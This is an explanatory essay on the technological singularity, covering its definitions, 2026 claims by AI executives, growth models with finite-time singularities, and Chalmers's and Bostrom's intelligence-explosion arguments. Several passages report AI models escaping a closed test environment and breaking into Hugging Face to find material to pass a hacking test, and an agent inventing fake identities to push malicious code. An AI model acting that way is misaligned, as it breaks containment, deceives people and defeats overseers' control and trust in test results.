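# The technological singularity: whether superhuman AI is imminent, and the transition before it

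## What is meant by the technological singularity

The technological singularity is the supposed point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast for humans to understand. The idea dates from the 1950s, but for most of its history, interest in it was largely limited to science-fiction writers, futurists and a few mathematicians. In 2026, several leaders of AI companies said the singularity had begun.

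"We are now, like, in the singularity," Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said on the podcast *Relentless* in July. He added that he and his colleagues used to discuss this moment at lunch without being serious about it (Zahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*). Elon Musk had made the same declaration in January. Others followed, including the founders of the payments company Stripe (Kahn, 2026, *Welcome to the singularity*). They told their investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January and that they had run the business on that basis since, though they called the word "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind, was more careful and spoke of the "foothills" of the singularity.

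Altman's remark came days after the embarrassing disclosure that two OpenAI models had escaped their closed environment during an internal test of hacking skill. The models had reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for material that would help them pass the test. To some readers, this looked like the arrival of the singularity.

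The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that none of the executives had defined the word, and he tried several definitions himself. He argued that an age of abundance has not come, that people have not merged with computers, and that technology has not grown beyond human control, since people can still switch the systems off and a person at OpenAI launched the test that ended at Hugging Face. He also thought that people can still see ahead into the future, and he called the idea that machines now exceed every human expert "laughable". Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), held that the word does have a precise meaning. It requires a system to improve itself repeatedly and to exceed human intelligence, and they argued that OpenAI's products do neither.

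Altman seems to have meant the gradual transformation he described in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", in which each new ability soon becomes routine. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasts this singularity, which can begin while people remain in control and daily life looks normal, with the older idea of an unmistakable break. A gradual process can start before either of Riemer and Peter's conditions is met, so much of the disagreement is about what "singularity" means.

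### How the word acquired its meanings

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or otherwise not well behaved. For example, 1/*x* has no value at *x* = 0 and grows without limit in magnitude as *x* approaches 0. Stanislaw Ulam (1958) applied the word to history in *John von Neumann*, a memoir of the mathematician who created game theory and helped to develop the electronic computer. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not go on. In this single sentence of a long memoir, Ulam does not mention thinking machines, give a date or say which of the two men used the word, though later writers credit von Neumann.

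In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left people far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the twentieth century ended. He did not try to predict how later machines would work, since machines would design them, and asked "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Good did not use the word "singularity", but the paper already describes both runaway improvement in machine intelligence and people's inability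 to predict what follows.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993) linked the word "singularity" to superhuman machine intelligence and popularized both the word and the idea. Vinge, who taught mathematics and wrote science fiction, first noticed the problem as a novelist, because writers who extrapolated carefully kept meeting "an opaque wall across the future". The essay predicts that within thirty years people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence and that the human era will end shortly afterwards. Vinge reasoned by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. Minds that ran such experiments much faster still would open a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. Vinge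 called this "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

Later retellings of the essay tend to omit two details. Vinge named four routes to the singularity, only one of which is a superhumanly intelligent computer. The others are large networks that "wake up" together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge also distinguished his idea from Ulam's. He thought von Neumann had still been talking about normal progress, and that without superhuman intellect the world would only get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. Riemer and Peter attribute their two-part definition to Vinge, but he considered superhumanity the essence of the singularity and only saw no reason to rule out repeated self-improvement.

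The inventor Ray Kurzweil widened the term again in *The Singularity is Near* (2005), defining it as a future period in which fast, deep technological change irreversibly transforms human life. He holds that information technology improves exponentially and at a predictable rate, so that the twenty-first century will contain something like twenty thousand years of progress instead of a hundred, as MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011) relates. In his view, people miss this because they assume that the recent pace of progress will continue unchanged. He also expected humans to be part of the change, and in *Reinventing humanity* (2006) he describes people combining their own brain power with that of their machines. The 2005 book put human-level AI at about 2029 and the merger at about 2045, and *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) kept both dates. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong, in *Review of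 Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, found Kurzweil's definition vaguer than the earlier ones, which had at least picked out an event. It also fits oddly with Vinge's, because Kurzweil gives a timetable for a future that Vinge thought could not be foreseen.

### Three senses that come apart

Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was frustrated that these ideas were being mashed into what he called "Singularity paste", and he sorted them into three schools in a classification that is still useful.

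In Vinge's sense, the singularity is a point beyond which the future can't be predicted, because to know what a mind much cleverer than yours will do, you would have to be that clever yourself. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict its moves could play chess at its level.

In Good's sense, the singularity is the intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers defines this as a rapid increase to far beyond human intelligence, as each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows when each fission sets off, on average, more than one other. Similarly, an intelligence explosion requires each improvement in intelligence to lead to more than one further improvement of similar size.

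Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean steadily accelerating technical change. Existing technology is used to make new technology, so each century brings more change than the last. In the strong version, progress follows curves smooth enough for forecasters to predict when particular inventions will arrive.

Steady acceleration and an intelligence explosion differ in whether the doubling time changes. In the simplest form of steady acceleration, a measure of technology might double every two years, going from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8. Each step is larger than the one before, so change feels faster and faster to people living through it, but the doubling time stays the same. In an intelligence explosion, the doubling time shrinks, for example from two years to one, then to six months, because the researchers improve along with the technology they are researching.

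Any of the three claims can be true while the other two are false. Acceleration, for example, could happen without an intelligence explosion or a horizon beyond which prediction fails. Human engineers with ever better tools might keep technology doubling for a century without building a machine that outthinks them, and anyone could forecast the result by extending the trend.

An intelligence explosion does not need a smooth curve leading up to it. Research could stall for a decade until one system crossed the threshold. Some things would also remain predictable during an explosion. A spectator who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still say who is going to win, and if Good's machine were docile, the people who set its goals would know roughly what outcome to expect. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) argues that a rapid explosion inside the laboratories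 could take far longer to change daily life, because companies have to redesign their work and governments have to acquire expertise.

A prediction horizon without an intelligence explosion is harder to picture, but one of Vinge's other routes could produce it. If brain implants made a few thousand people far cleverer than everyone else but then proved very hard to improve, nobody outside the group could foresee what it would do, even though improvements would not be leading rapidly to further improvements.

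Yudkowsky noticed that the three ideas support each other in their mild forms but contradict each other in their strong forms, so the strong forms cannot all be true. For example, extending today's curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman machines, contradicts Vinge's claim that nobody can predict what happens after they arrive. It also contradicts Good's idea, because machines that think faster than people would bend the curve upward.

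### The machines and the terms

The systems in dispute are mostly large language models. A large language model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next fragment. To train it, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through the network, and after each batch an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct next fragment more likely. The model is then trained on tasks that a program or a person can grade, which strengthens whatever produced good answers. After training, the weights stay fixed. To run the model, a computer feeds it some text, takes one fragment of output, adds it to the text and repeats. An agent is a model run in a loop by an ordinary program, which gives it a goal, carries out the actions it writes down, such as running code or opening a web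 page, and returns the results as more text.

Riemer and Peter rest much of their case on the fact that a model's weights are fixed. They write that the model that broke into Hugging Face was identical afterwards and had learned nothing from the episode, and that a cleverer model requires a new training run, with data that people have selected, tens of thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of energy. This is all correct, but it weakens the case for the singularity less than they suppose. Good's argument requires a machine to design a better machine, which it can do without rewriting itself while running. A model whose own weights never change could still write the training code, produce the data and choose the experiments for its successor, and the loop would then run from one model to the next. Recursion depends on how much of that work people still do, so Riemer and Peter make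 a better point when they observe that people start every one of these loops.

Their other objection is that "surpass" implies a single scale of intelligence for humans and machines, when AI already far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. Good's definition avoids this problem because a machine that beat the best people at every intellectual activity would have surpassed them on any scale. The definition is therefore very demanding, since it excludes a system that is superhuman at mathematics but hopeless at something a child can do.

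Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Writers set the level differently (Marcus asks for performance as good as the best human's), so a predicted date for AGI means little without the forecaster's definition. Superintelligence is AI that does far better than the best human experts in practically every intellectual field. Vinge distinguished a weak kind, which thinks like a person but much faster, from a strong kind, which thinks better. He doubted that speed alone would be enough, since a dog's mind run for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight. Compute is computing power, which developers use to train models, run them and test new ideas.

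Recursive self-improvement is AI contributing to the research that produces its successors, whether people do most of the work or none. By this definition, it comes in degrees and has already started. Axios reserves "full" recursive self-improvement for AI that repeatedly helps build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. An intelligence explosion is a still stronger condition, in which self-improvement is powerful enough to keep AI progress accelerating.

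As of December 2026, AI systems write software better than the vast majority of professional engineers, in the judgement of Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic (*Import AI 477*, 2026). In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers by a model it had not yet released. The papers addressed more than 370 open problems, including some of the most famous in the field. Researchers have used AI to design viruses from scratch. Drugs designed largely by AI are in clinical trials, and AI systems increasingly operate laboratory equipment by themselves. These skills have also caused trouble. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in August that an Anthropic agent had invented fake identities during a test and tried to talk a real software developer into approving malicious code. In AI research, people still select the goals, validate the results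 and oversee the computing infrastructure.

### Whether it has begun

If the singularity is the point at which prediction fails, we can test whether it has arrived by asking whether informed people can still foresee the next few years about as well as they used to. In "The Gentle Singularity", as Fortune (2025) reported, Altman wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems able to "figure out novel insights", and it did. His accurate forecast counts against his own position, because it suggests that the singularity has not arrived. One good forecast by a well-placed insider is thin evidence, but nobody on Altman's side of the argument has offered evidence that forecasting has broken down.

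Mathematics is the field where AI comes closest to exceeding human understanding. Some mathematicians told Kahn that people will need months, perhaps years, to work through OpenAI's proofs and understand them, so in that one field results are arriving faster than anyone can absorb them. But people posed the problems and can in time follow the answers, so the results are not yet beyond human understanding. Vinge expected symptoms of an approaching singularity, such as automation reaching higher and higher levels of work and radical ideas becoming commonplace ever faster, and 2026 fits that description rather well.

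An intelligence explosion is under way if each generation of AI produces a more capable one with little human help and at shrinking intervals. By that test, it has not begun. Axios reports that the industry has yet to achieve full recursive self-improvement, though the same report features many executives who say the threshold has been crossed. Altman made clear in 2025 that his own claim did not yet refer to completely automated self-improvement. Parts of the loop do exist. Clark says that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years, and the company expects that its model Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. But code is a poor measure of discovery, because a laboratory can write ten times as much of it and learn only a little faster.

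The Hugging Face incident does not settle the question either way. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would involve more than escaping the test environment. The AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself, and neither happened. OpenAI was able to shut the models down. Loss of control is also distinct from all three senses of "singularity", since a company can lose control of a mediocre program, and Good allowed for an ultraintelligent machine that obeyed.

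The believers' real evidence is for steady acceleration. When Clark told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun, he meant that AI is speeding up science as a whole. He argued that for half a century the number of researchers had grown rapidly while research productivity fell, and that AI can now reverse this. The mathematical papers support that claim best, because they add many results without adding mathematicians. Biology and robotics offer promising cases, but not nearly as many.

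According to Stripe's figures, incorporations through its service for founding companies more than doubled from January, new sign-ups rose 50 per cent on the year before, and the median new customer was earning 50 per cent more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage. One-person firms are up 20 per cent since 2025, while the formation of larger firms has stayed roughly flat, according to a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis that Kahn also reports. That looks like AI agents replacing a founder's first few employees. It is a real change in how people start companies, but one year's jump is too little evidence to tell whether the rate will keep rising. Marcus also points to a contrary trend, quoting a *Wall Street Journal* report that some large employers are hiring again because of AI's costs and limitations.

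So Altman's sentence is defensible in Kurzweil's sense, at least for software and mathematics, but false in Good's sense and, so far, in Vinge's. Kurzweil's sense is easy to satisfy if it requires only accelerating technological progress. Ulam and von Neumann were already discussing such progress in the 1950s, so by that standard the singularity had begun by then. Kurzweil's full definition also requires an irreversible transformation of human life, which is not yet evident in daily life in December 2026. Even Marcus conceded that Hassabis's "foothills" was the safer word.

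The open question is therefore whether superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes the best experts in practically every field, is imminent. "Imminent" here means within about five years of December 2026, or by the end of 2031. Some forecasts and company plans concern only one or two years, and in those cases the period is given with the claim. Five years covers most of what the believers predict. It also covers what Marcus denies, since he thinks superintelligence will most likely not arrive this decade. A person can accept all the evidence for acceleration in 2026 and still doubt that superintelligence is imminent, because the speed of progress is little evidence of how much further AI has to go.

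## Growth that reaches infinity in finite time

Ulam's singularity was a metaphor, but some simple models of growth contain a mathematical one. In these models, a quantity speeds up its own growth so strongly that it passes every finite level before a fixed date, which is called a finite-time singularity. On a graph, the curve rises ever more steeply towards a vertical line, called an asymptote, without reaching it.

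Let *A* stand for whatever is growing, such as a population or the ability of an AI system. The usual model is

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ᵖ

Here d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which *A* grows, *k* sets the overall pace, and the exponent *p* sets how strongly the current level of *A* affects that speed.

Suppose *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.1 per year. If *p* = 0, growth is linear. *A* gains 0.1 every year regardless of its level and reaches 2 after ten years. If *p* = 1, growth is exponential. The speed is proportional to *A*, which doubles every 6.9 years and reaches about 2.7 after ten. If *p* = 2, growth is hyperbolic. Doubling *A* quadruples its speed, so the first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5 and the one after that 1.25, and infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. *A* reaches 10 after nine years and 100 after 9.9 years, and is undefined at ten years.

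Any *p* above 1 produces an asymptote. If *A* starts at 1, the asymptote is at time 1/((*p* − 1)*k*), so lowering *p* from 2 to 1.1 only postpones it from ten years to a hundred. The curves are also hard to tell apart at first. After two years, the linear, exponential and hyperbolic versions of the example have reached 1.20, 1.22 and 1.25.

### The doomsday formula

The best-known use of hyperbolic growth is a forecast of infinite human population by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*. They were electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, and they objected to the way biologists modelled populations. In a bottle of fruit flies, crowding slows growth because the flies compete for food. People can talk to each other and cooperate, so the engineers supposed that a larger population would be better at overcoming nature and would therefore grow at a faster rate. They fitted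 this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s and got

*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the calendar year. This corresponds to *p* ≈ 2.01, so each doubling takes about half of the time that remains before the asymptote. The estimates typically lay within about 7 per cent of the curve. The date 2026.87 is 13 November 2026, a Friday, though the fit had a margin of 5.5 years either way and the choice of day was a joke. By the engineers' reckoning, Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. Run backwards, it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

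The formula gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, when there were about 3.0 billion, and 5.0 billion for 1990, when there were 5.3 billion. In 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday, the population was still above the formula's figure, as Willms noted in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* After that, the forecasts were far too high. The formula gives about 27 billion for 2020 and 45 billion for 15 November 2022, the day the population reached 8 billion, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026*. On the predicted doomsday, there were about 8.3 billion people, and Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) puts growth for the year at 0.83 per cent.

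The growth rate diverged from the formula much earlier than the total population did. The formula implies growth of 1.5 per cent a year in 1960, 2.1 per cent in 1980 and 2.7 per cent in 1990. Real growth peaked at about 2 per cent in the 1960s and then declined. But the population had already risen above the formula's predictions, which hid the change for decades, and the totals still seemed to support the model in 1990.

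People began having fewer children. The world's birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, Shendruk (2026) reports in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. Women had 3.3 children on average in 1990 and 2.3 in 2024, and United Nations demographers expect population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. An analysis covered in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) found that fertility has probably already fallen too low to replace the present generation.

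Von Foerster and colleagues had called for something like this, a "peoplo-stat" control mechanism that would hold population steady by bringing the average family down to just over two children. Families shrank to about that size without any worldwide mechanism. Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who discussed the paper with von Foerster, argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that von Foerster never believed the date. Rocha reads the paper as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that extrapolation fails for systems that can regulate themselves.

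### Why the curve fitted, and why it broke

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer later proposed a theory to explain the engineers' curve. He assumed that technology improves at a rate proportional to population, because a larger population contains more people lucky or clever enough to invent something, and an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. He also assumed, following Malthus, that population rises until the available technology can support no more people. Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to its size, which is the case *p* = 2.

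Kremer tested this on population estimates that go back a million years. Growth was less than 0.001 per cent a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037 per cent a year from then to the year 1, and 0.073 per cent a year from the year 1 to 1600. Across the whole period, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. The early figures are rough, but three other sets of estimates gave similar results.

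World totals cannot show that population caused the acceleration, because many other things were changing too. Better evidence comes from the end of the last ice age, when rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from one another. If more people produce more inventions, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the regions' technology ranked in order of their land area, from the Old World down to Tasmania, which lacked even the boomerang, and Flinders Island, whose last inhabitants had died out long before. Kremer puts the odds of this order arising by chance at 1 in 120. But five regions are a very small sample, and they also differed in their crops and animals.

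Kremer's model has an asymptote in its simplest form, but it also explains why population never got near one. People can have only so many children, so as technology keeps accelerating, it eventually grows faster than population and income per person rises. Richer people then choose smaller families, and population growth slows without famine or collapse.

The blogger Scott Alexander drew the connection to AI in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019). For most of history, better technology fed more people, and more people produced better technology. That loop broke when extra wealth stopped leading to extra people. AI might repair it by turning money into researchers directly, since a company that can afford more chips can run more copies of a model. The failure of the 1960 forecast therefore doesn't rule out an explosion driven by AI, but it does show that a model of a feedback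 loop can fit nineteen centuries of data and then fail because one link in the loop breaks.

### Faster than exponential, with no asymptote

Most recent models of an intelligence explosion use the equation above, in which all growth faster than exponential ends in an asymptote. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this is a peculiarity of raising *A* to a power. His counterexample is

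d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*

Under this equation the growth rate rises with *A*, so *A* eventually overtakes every exponential. With suitable units, *A* squares in each period, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then over 4 billion. This growth is double-exponential, but *A* is still finite at every date.

Growth under *A* log *A* has no asymptote because infinitely many doublings take infinitely long. When *p* = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2. Under *A* log *A*, the doubling times shrink more slowly, roughly as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. That series has no finite total, because ⅓ + ¼ is more than ½, and so is the sum of the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. Ord's general test is the same sum done with calculus. If growth follows d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*), and *f*(*A*) stays positive, there is a singularity exactly when the integral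 of 1/*f*(*A*) from the starting level to infinity is finite.

A growth rate like *A* log *A* could arise if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as the others multiplied. Kurzweil favoured this form too, because he doubted that anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". But in these smooth equations, only a very narrow range lies between exponential growth and an asymptote. Squaring log *A* brings the asymptote back, and slight diminishing returns to research would remove the faster-than-exponential growth. Ord says he would have regarded this case as little more than a footnote if smooth equations were the right model.

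### How long one turn of the loop takes

Equations for continuous growth do not quite fit AI, because AI systems do not improve smoothly. A company has to design and train a model before it can use it to help build the next one. Ord compares this to a microphone placed too near its own loudspeaker. The howl sounds continuous, but it rises in steps because the sound has to cross the room before the microphone can pick it up again. With the microphone 30 metres away, each step would last about a tenth of a second. In AI research, a step can last months or years.

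If *A* grows in yearly steps, it can't become infinite by any date, because only a finite number of steps come before that date and each adds a finite amount. Suppose that each turn of the loop takes one year and adds *A*² to *A*, starting from 1. Over five years, *A* goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. In the smooth version, *A* becomes infinite after one year.

The only way round this is for the steps themselves to get shorter. Ord calls the time that one full turn takes the generation time, and proves that a loop with discrete steps has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

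- the generation times add up to a finite total;
- *A* grows without bound as the turns continue.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many turns are complete by any given date, so *A* is still finite. If *A* cannot exceed some level, it stays finite even after infinitely many turns. If the generation times have a finite total and *A* has no upper limit, infinitely many turns are complete by a fixed date, and *A* has passed every level by then.

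Both conditions must hold. If the generation times shrink as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, there is no singularity, however large the gain from each generation. If they halve every time, there is a singularity even when each generation adds only 1 to *A*. An asymptote therefore depends mainly on how the loop shortens, and the size of each improvement hardly matters. Ord obtains the same behaviour without discrete generations of models, using a smooth equation in which the current growth rate depends on the level of *A* some time earlier. If that delay is fixed, there is no singularity.

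The theorem also shows that the doomsday formula would have failed even if birth rates had not fallen. The formula predicted that by the end of 2025 the population would be doubling every six months, which is shorter than a pregnancy. A human generation takes decades and cannot shrink towards zero, so no birth rate could have made the population infinite.

### Solomonoff's four years

AI is a more plausible candidate because computers can get faster. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), by the machine learning theorist Ray Solomonoff, describes how this might happen. Ord gives a simplified version. Suppose AI systems do all the research needed to make computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes 2 years. The AI researchers now run twice as fast, so they need only 1 year for the next doubling, then half a year, then a quarter. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,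 at which point computing speed is infinite.

Solomonoff's own model also included money. In it, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial, and a fixed yearly budget buys more artificial ones as prices fall. If each year's budget could buy the equivalent of the entire human computer-science community at starting prices, growth reaches infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth 21.51 years, less than five times as long as with the full budget. Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations are breaking down, and that "though infinity is a bit high", a hundredfold increase within the 11 years seemed very likely.

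Suppose no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because engineers need that long to make and install new chips. The table compares this case with Solomonoff's series and with steady doubling every two years, all starting from a computing speed of 1.

| Years from start | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling time keeps halving | Doubling time halves, but never below 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
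| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | 5.7 | no value | 512 |
| 10 | 32 | no value | 537 million |

The floor makes no difference for the first three and three-quarter years, so an observer could not detect it from the speeds alone during that time. After that, growth is ordinary exponential growth, with speed rising sixteenfold every year. At the original pace, a sixteenfold rise would have taken eight years.

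The length of the shortest possible step therefore matters more than whether the curve has an asymptote. If steps could shrink to a day but no further, speed would rise about a billionfold in a month, which might as well be a singularity. With a minimum of a year, people would have time to examine each generation before the next arrived.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. AI research contains many feedback loops that run at very different speeds. Rewriting the program that runs an agent can take seconds, improving the main training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. The fastest loops also run out of improvements soonest. An agent that keeps rewriting its own program without changing the underlying model will probably find a few gains and then stall.

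### The phases of an explosion and its possible ceilings

If there is a floor on the length of the loop, an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. At first, human researchers drive progress and AI improves exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the research, the loop gets shorter and the growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential. Once the loop is as short as it can be, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed, provided each turn still improves AI by the same proportion. (If each turn added only a fixed amount, growth would become linear.) Finally, improvements run out and the curve flattens into an S-shape. The faster-than-exponential phase falls between two exponential ones, and a hyperbola could describe part of it well even though growth would never reach infinity in finite time.

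Ord lists six ceilings at which the curve might flatten. Intelligence itself sets the highest, since even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and would still lose a game in which the other side had too great an advantage. Resources set a lower ceiling, because the solar system has only one star to supply energy and expansion beyond it would be slow. Silicon chips may reach their limits far below what physics allows, and neural networks may reach theirs far below what the best possible algorithms could achieve. Training data may lack whole kinds of knowledge, especially things people never put into words. Growth might also stop before any of these ceilings because of some weakness in the AI that started it.

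An intelligence explosion could be very fast and still stop short of superintelligence if the systems had nothing from which to learn some of the skills that human experts have. Discussions of an explosion often assume that it would end in something close to omniscience, but nothing in the mathematics supports that.

It would also be hard to recognise an explosion from growth figures alone. If some measure of AI ability rose by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, many readers of the economic models would call the growth hyperbolic, but the measure would stay finite at every date if that pattern continued. Whether there is a singularity depends on the whole future course of the curve, which no finite run of measurements can establish, and the answer may also depend on the choice of measure. Ord therefore suggests that governments require the leading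 AI companies to report their generation times, above all for the main stages of training. Generation times that kept getting shorter would be a warning sign, while if they stopped shrinking at several months, that would be some evidence that growth was settling into an exponential.

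## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

The equations for runaway growth assume that a more capable AI makes AI research go faster. Good's 1965 paper gave a reason to expect this, and the reasoning fits into five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
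4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. The result would be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

A machine that designs better than people do might still be unable to design anything better than itself. Chalmers closes this gap by pointing out that a machine built by people is one of the machines people can design, so if it can design something better than the best of those, it can design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successors, but it doesn't establish how large each improvement will be. Intelligence could rise from 1 to 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on without ever reaching 2, and Good's five steps don't rule that out.

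In 2010 Chalmers restated the argument so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false:

1. There will be human-level AI, meaning AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. If there is AI above the human level, there will be AI as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse.

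On the argument's timeline, human-level AI arrives "before long", which Chalmers takes to mean within centuries, and each later stage follows within decades of the one before. The argument could therefore be sound even if superintelligence is not imminent.

Every premise also holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to build more intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers keeps the definition narrow because if anything that prevented an explosion counted as a defeater, the argument would be trivially true. He thought the most likely defeater was a decision not to continue. When he discussed this at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff doubted that the US government would stop the research, since another country might then succeed first.

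### Reaching the human level and passing it

Chalmers gives two main reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain is a physical machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce what it does. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. The evolutionary argument is weaker than it looks, because however rarely intelligence evolves, anyone asking how hard it is to produce must live somewhere it did evolve. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made this point, and Chalmers afterwards relied mainly on brain simulation.

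AI has advanced through machine learning, which Chalmers listed as another possible route. In 2010 he wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. AI has since improved so much, especially in programming and mathematics, that anyone who rejects the premise today has to argue that its remaining failures will last for centuries.

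Whether AI then goes past the human level depends on the method used to reach it. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but Chalmers points out that carrying it out better does not produce cleverer babies. Similarly, simulating a brain more faithfully does not make it cleverer. With machine learning, however, developers can add data and compute or improve the learning procedure, and the resulting systems have far surpassed the best human players in chess and Go. There is less evidence from other fields. Ord notes that much recent progress comes from training on tasks whose answers a program can check, and that performance may level off where no such check exists.

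### The proportionality thesis

Getting from slightly superhuman AI to AI far more intelligent than people requires many improvements in a row. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer can build a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself.

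It would be enough for the thesis to hold for 49 generations, because at 10 per cent per generation intelligence rises a hundredfold in that time. It might fail sooner because of diminishing returns. In Chalmers's example, a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The table shows the total gain in this case and under gentler declines.

| Gain in successive generations | Highest level, starting from 1 | Generations needed for a hundredfold rise |
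|---|---|---|
| 10%, 5%, 2.5% … (halves each time) | 1.21 | never happens |
| 10%, 9%, 8.1% … (falls by a tenth each time) | 2.65 | never happens |
| 10%, 9.9%, 9.8% … (falls by a hundredth each time) | about 17,000 | 65 |
| 10%, 10%, 10% … (stays the same) | no limit | 49 |

Returns diminish in all of the first three rows, but the third still describes an enormous explosion. A sceptic therefore has to show that returns will diminish steeply enough to prevent one.

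Chalmers offers little evidence about that. He observes that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a huge difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. When the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that ever smaller gains add up to a finite total, Chalmers replied that his argument stipulates a minimum gain in each generation. That answers the logical point but leaves open whether real machines would achieve the minimum. He conceded that the whole argument may depend on the thesis, and was disappointed that none of the 26 articles written in response to his paper had focused on it.

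A teacher in one of his audiences offered an apt parody. In the parody, a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. This has the same form as Good's argument, yet nobody expects a teaching explosion, probably because no teacher can enlarge the limited capacity of pupils' brains. AI is different because its designers can enlarge the capacity of what they build, but Good's five steps don't include this fact.

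### Bostrom's formula

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument into a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted design effort going into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further unit of improvement takes. The formula is true by definition, as the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* points out, so the case for an explosion depends on how the two quantities change as AI improves.

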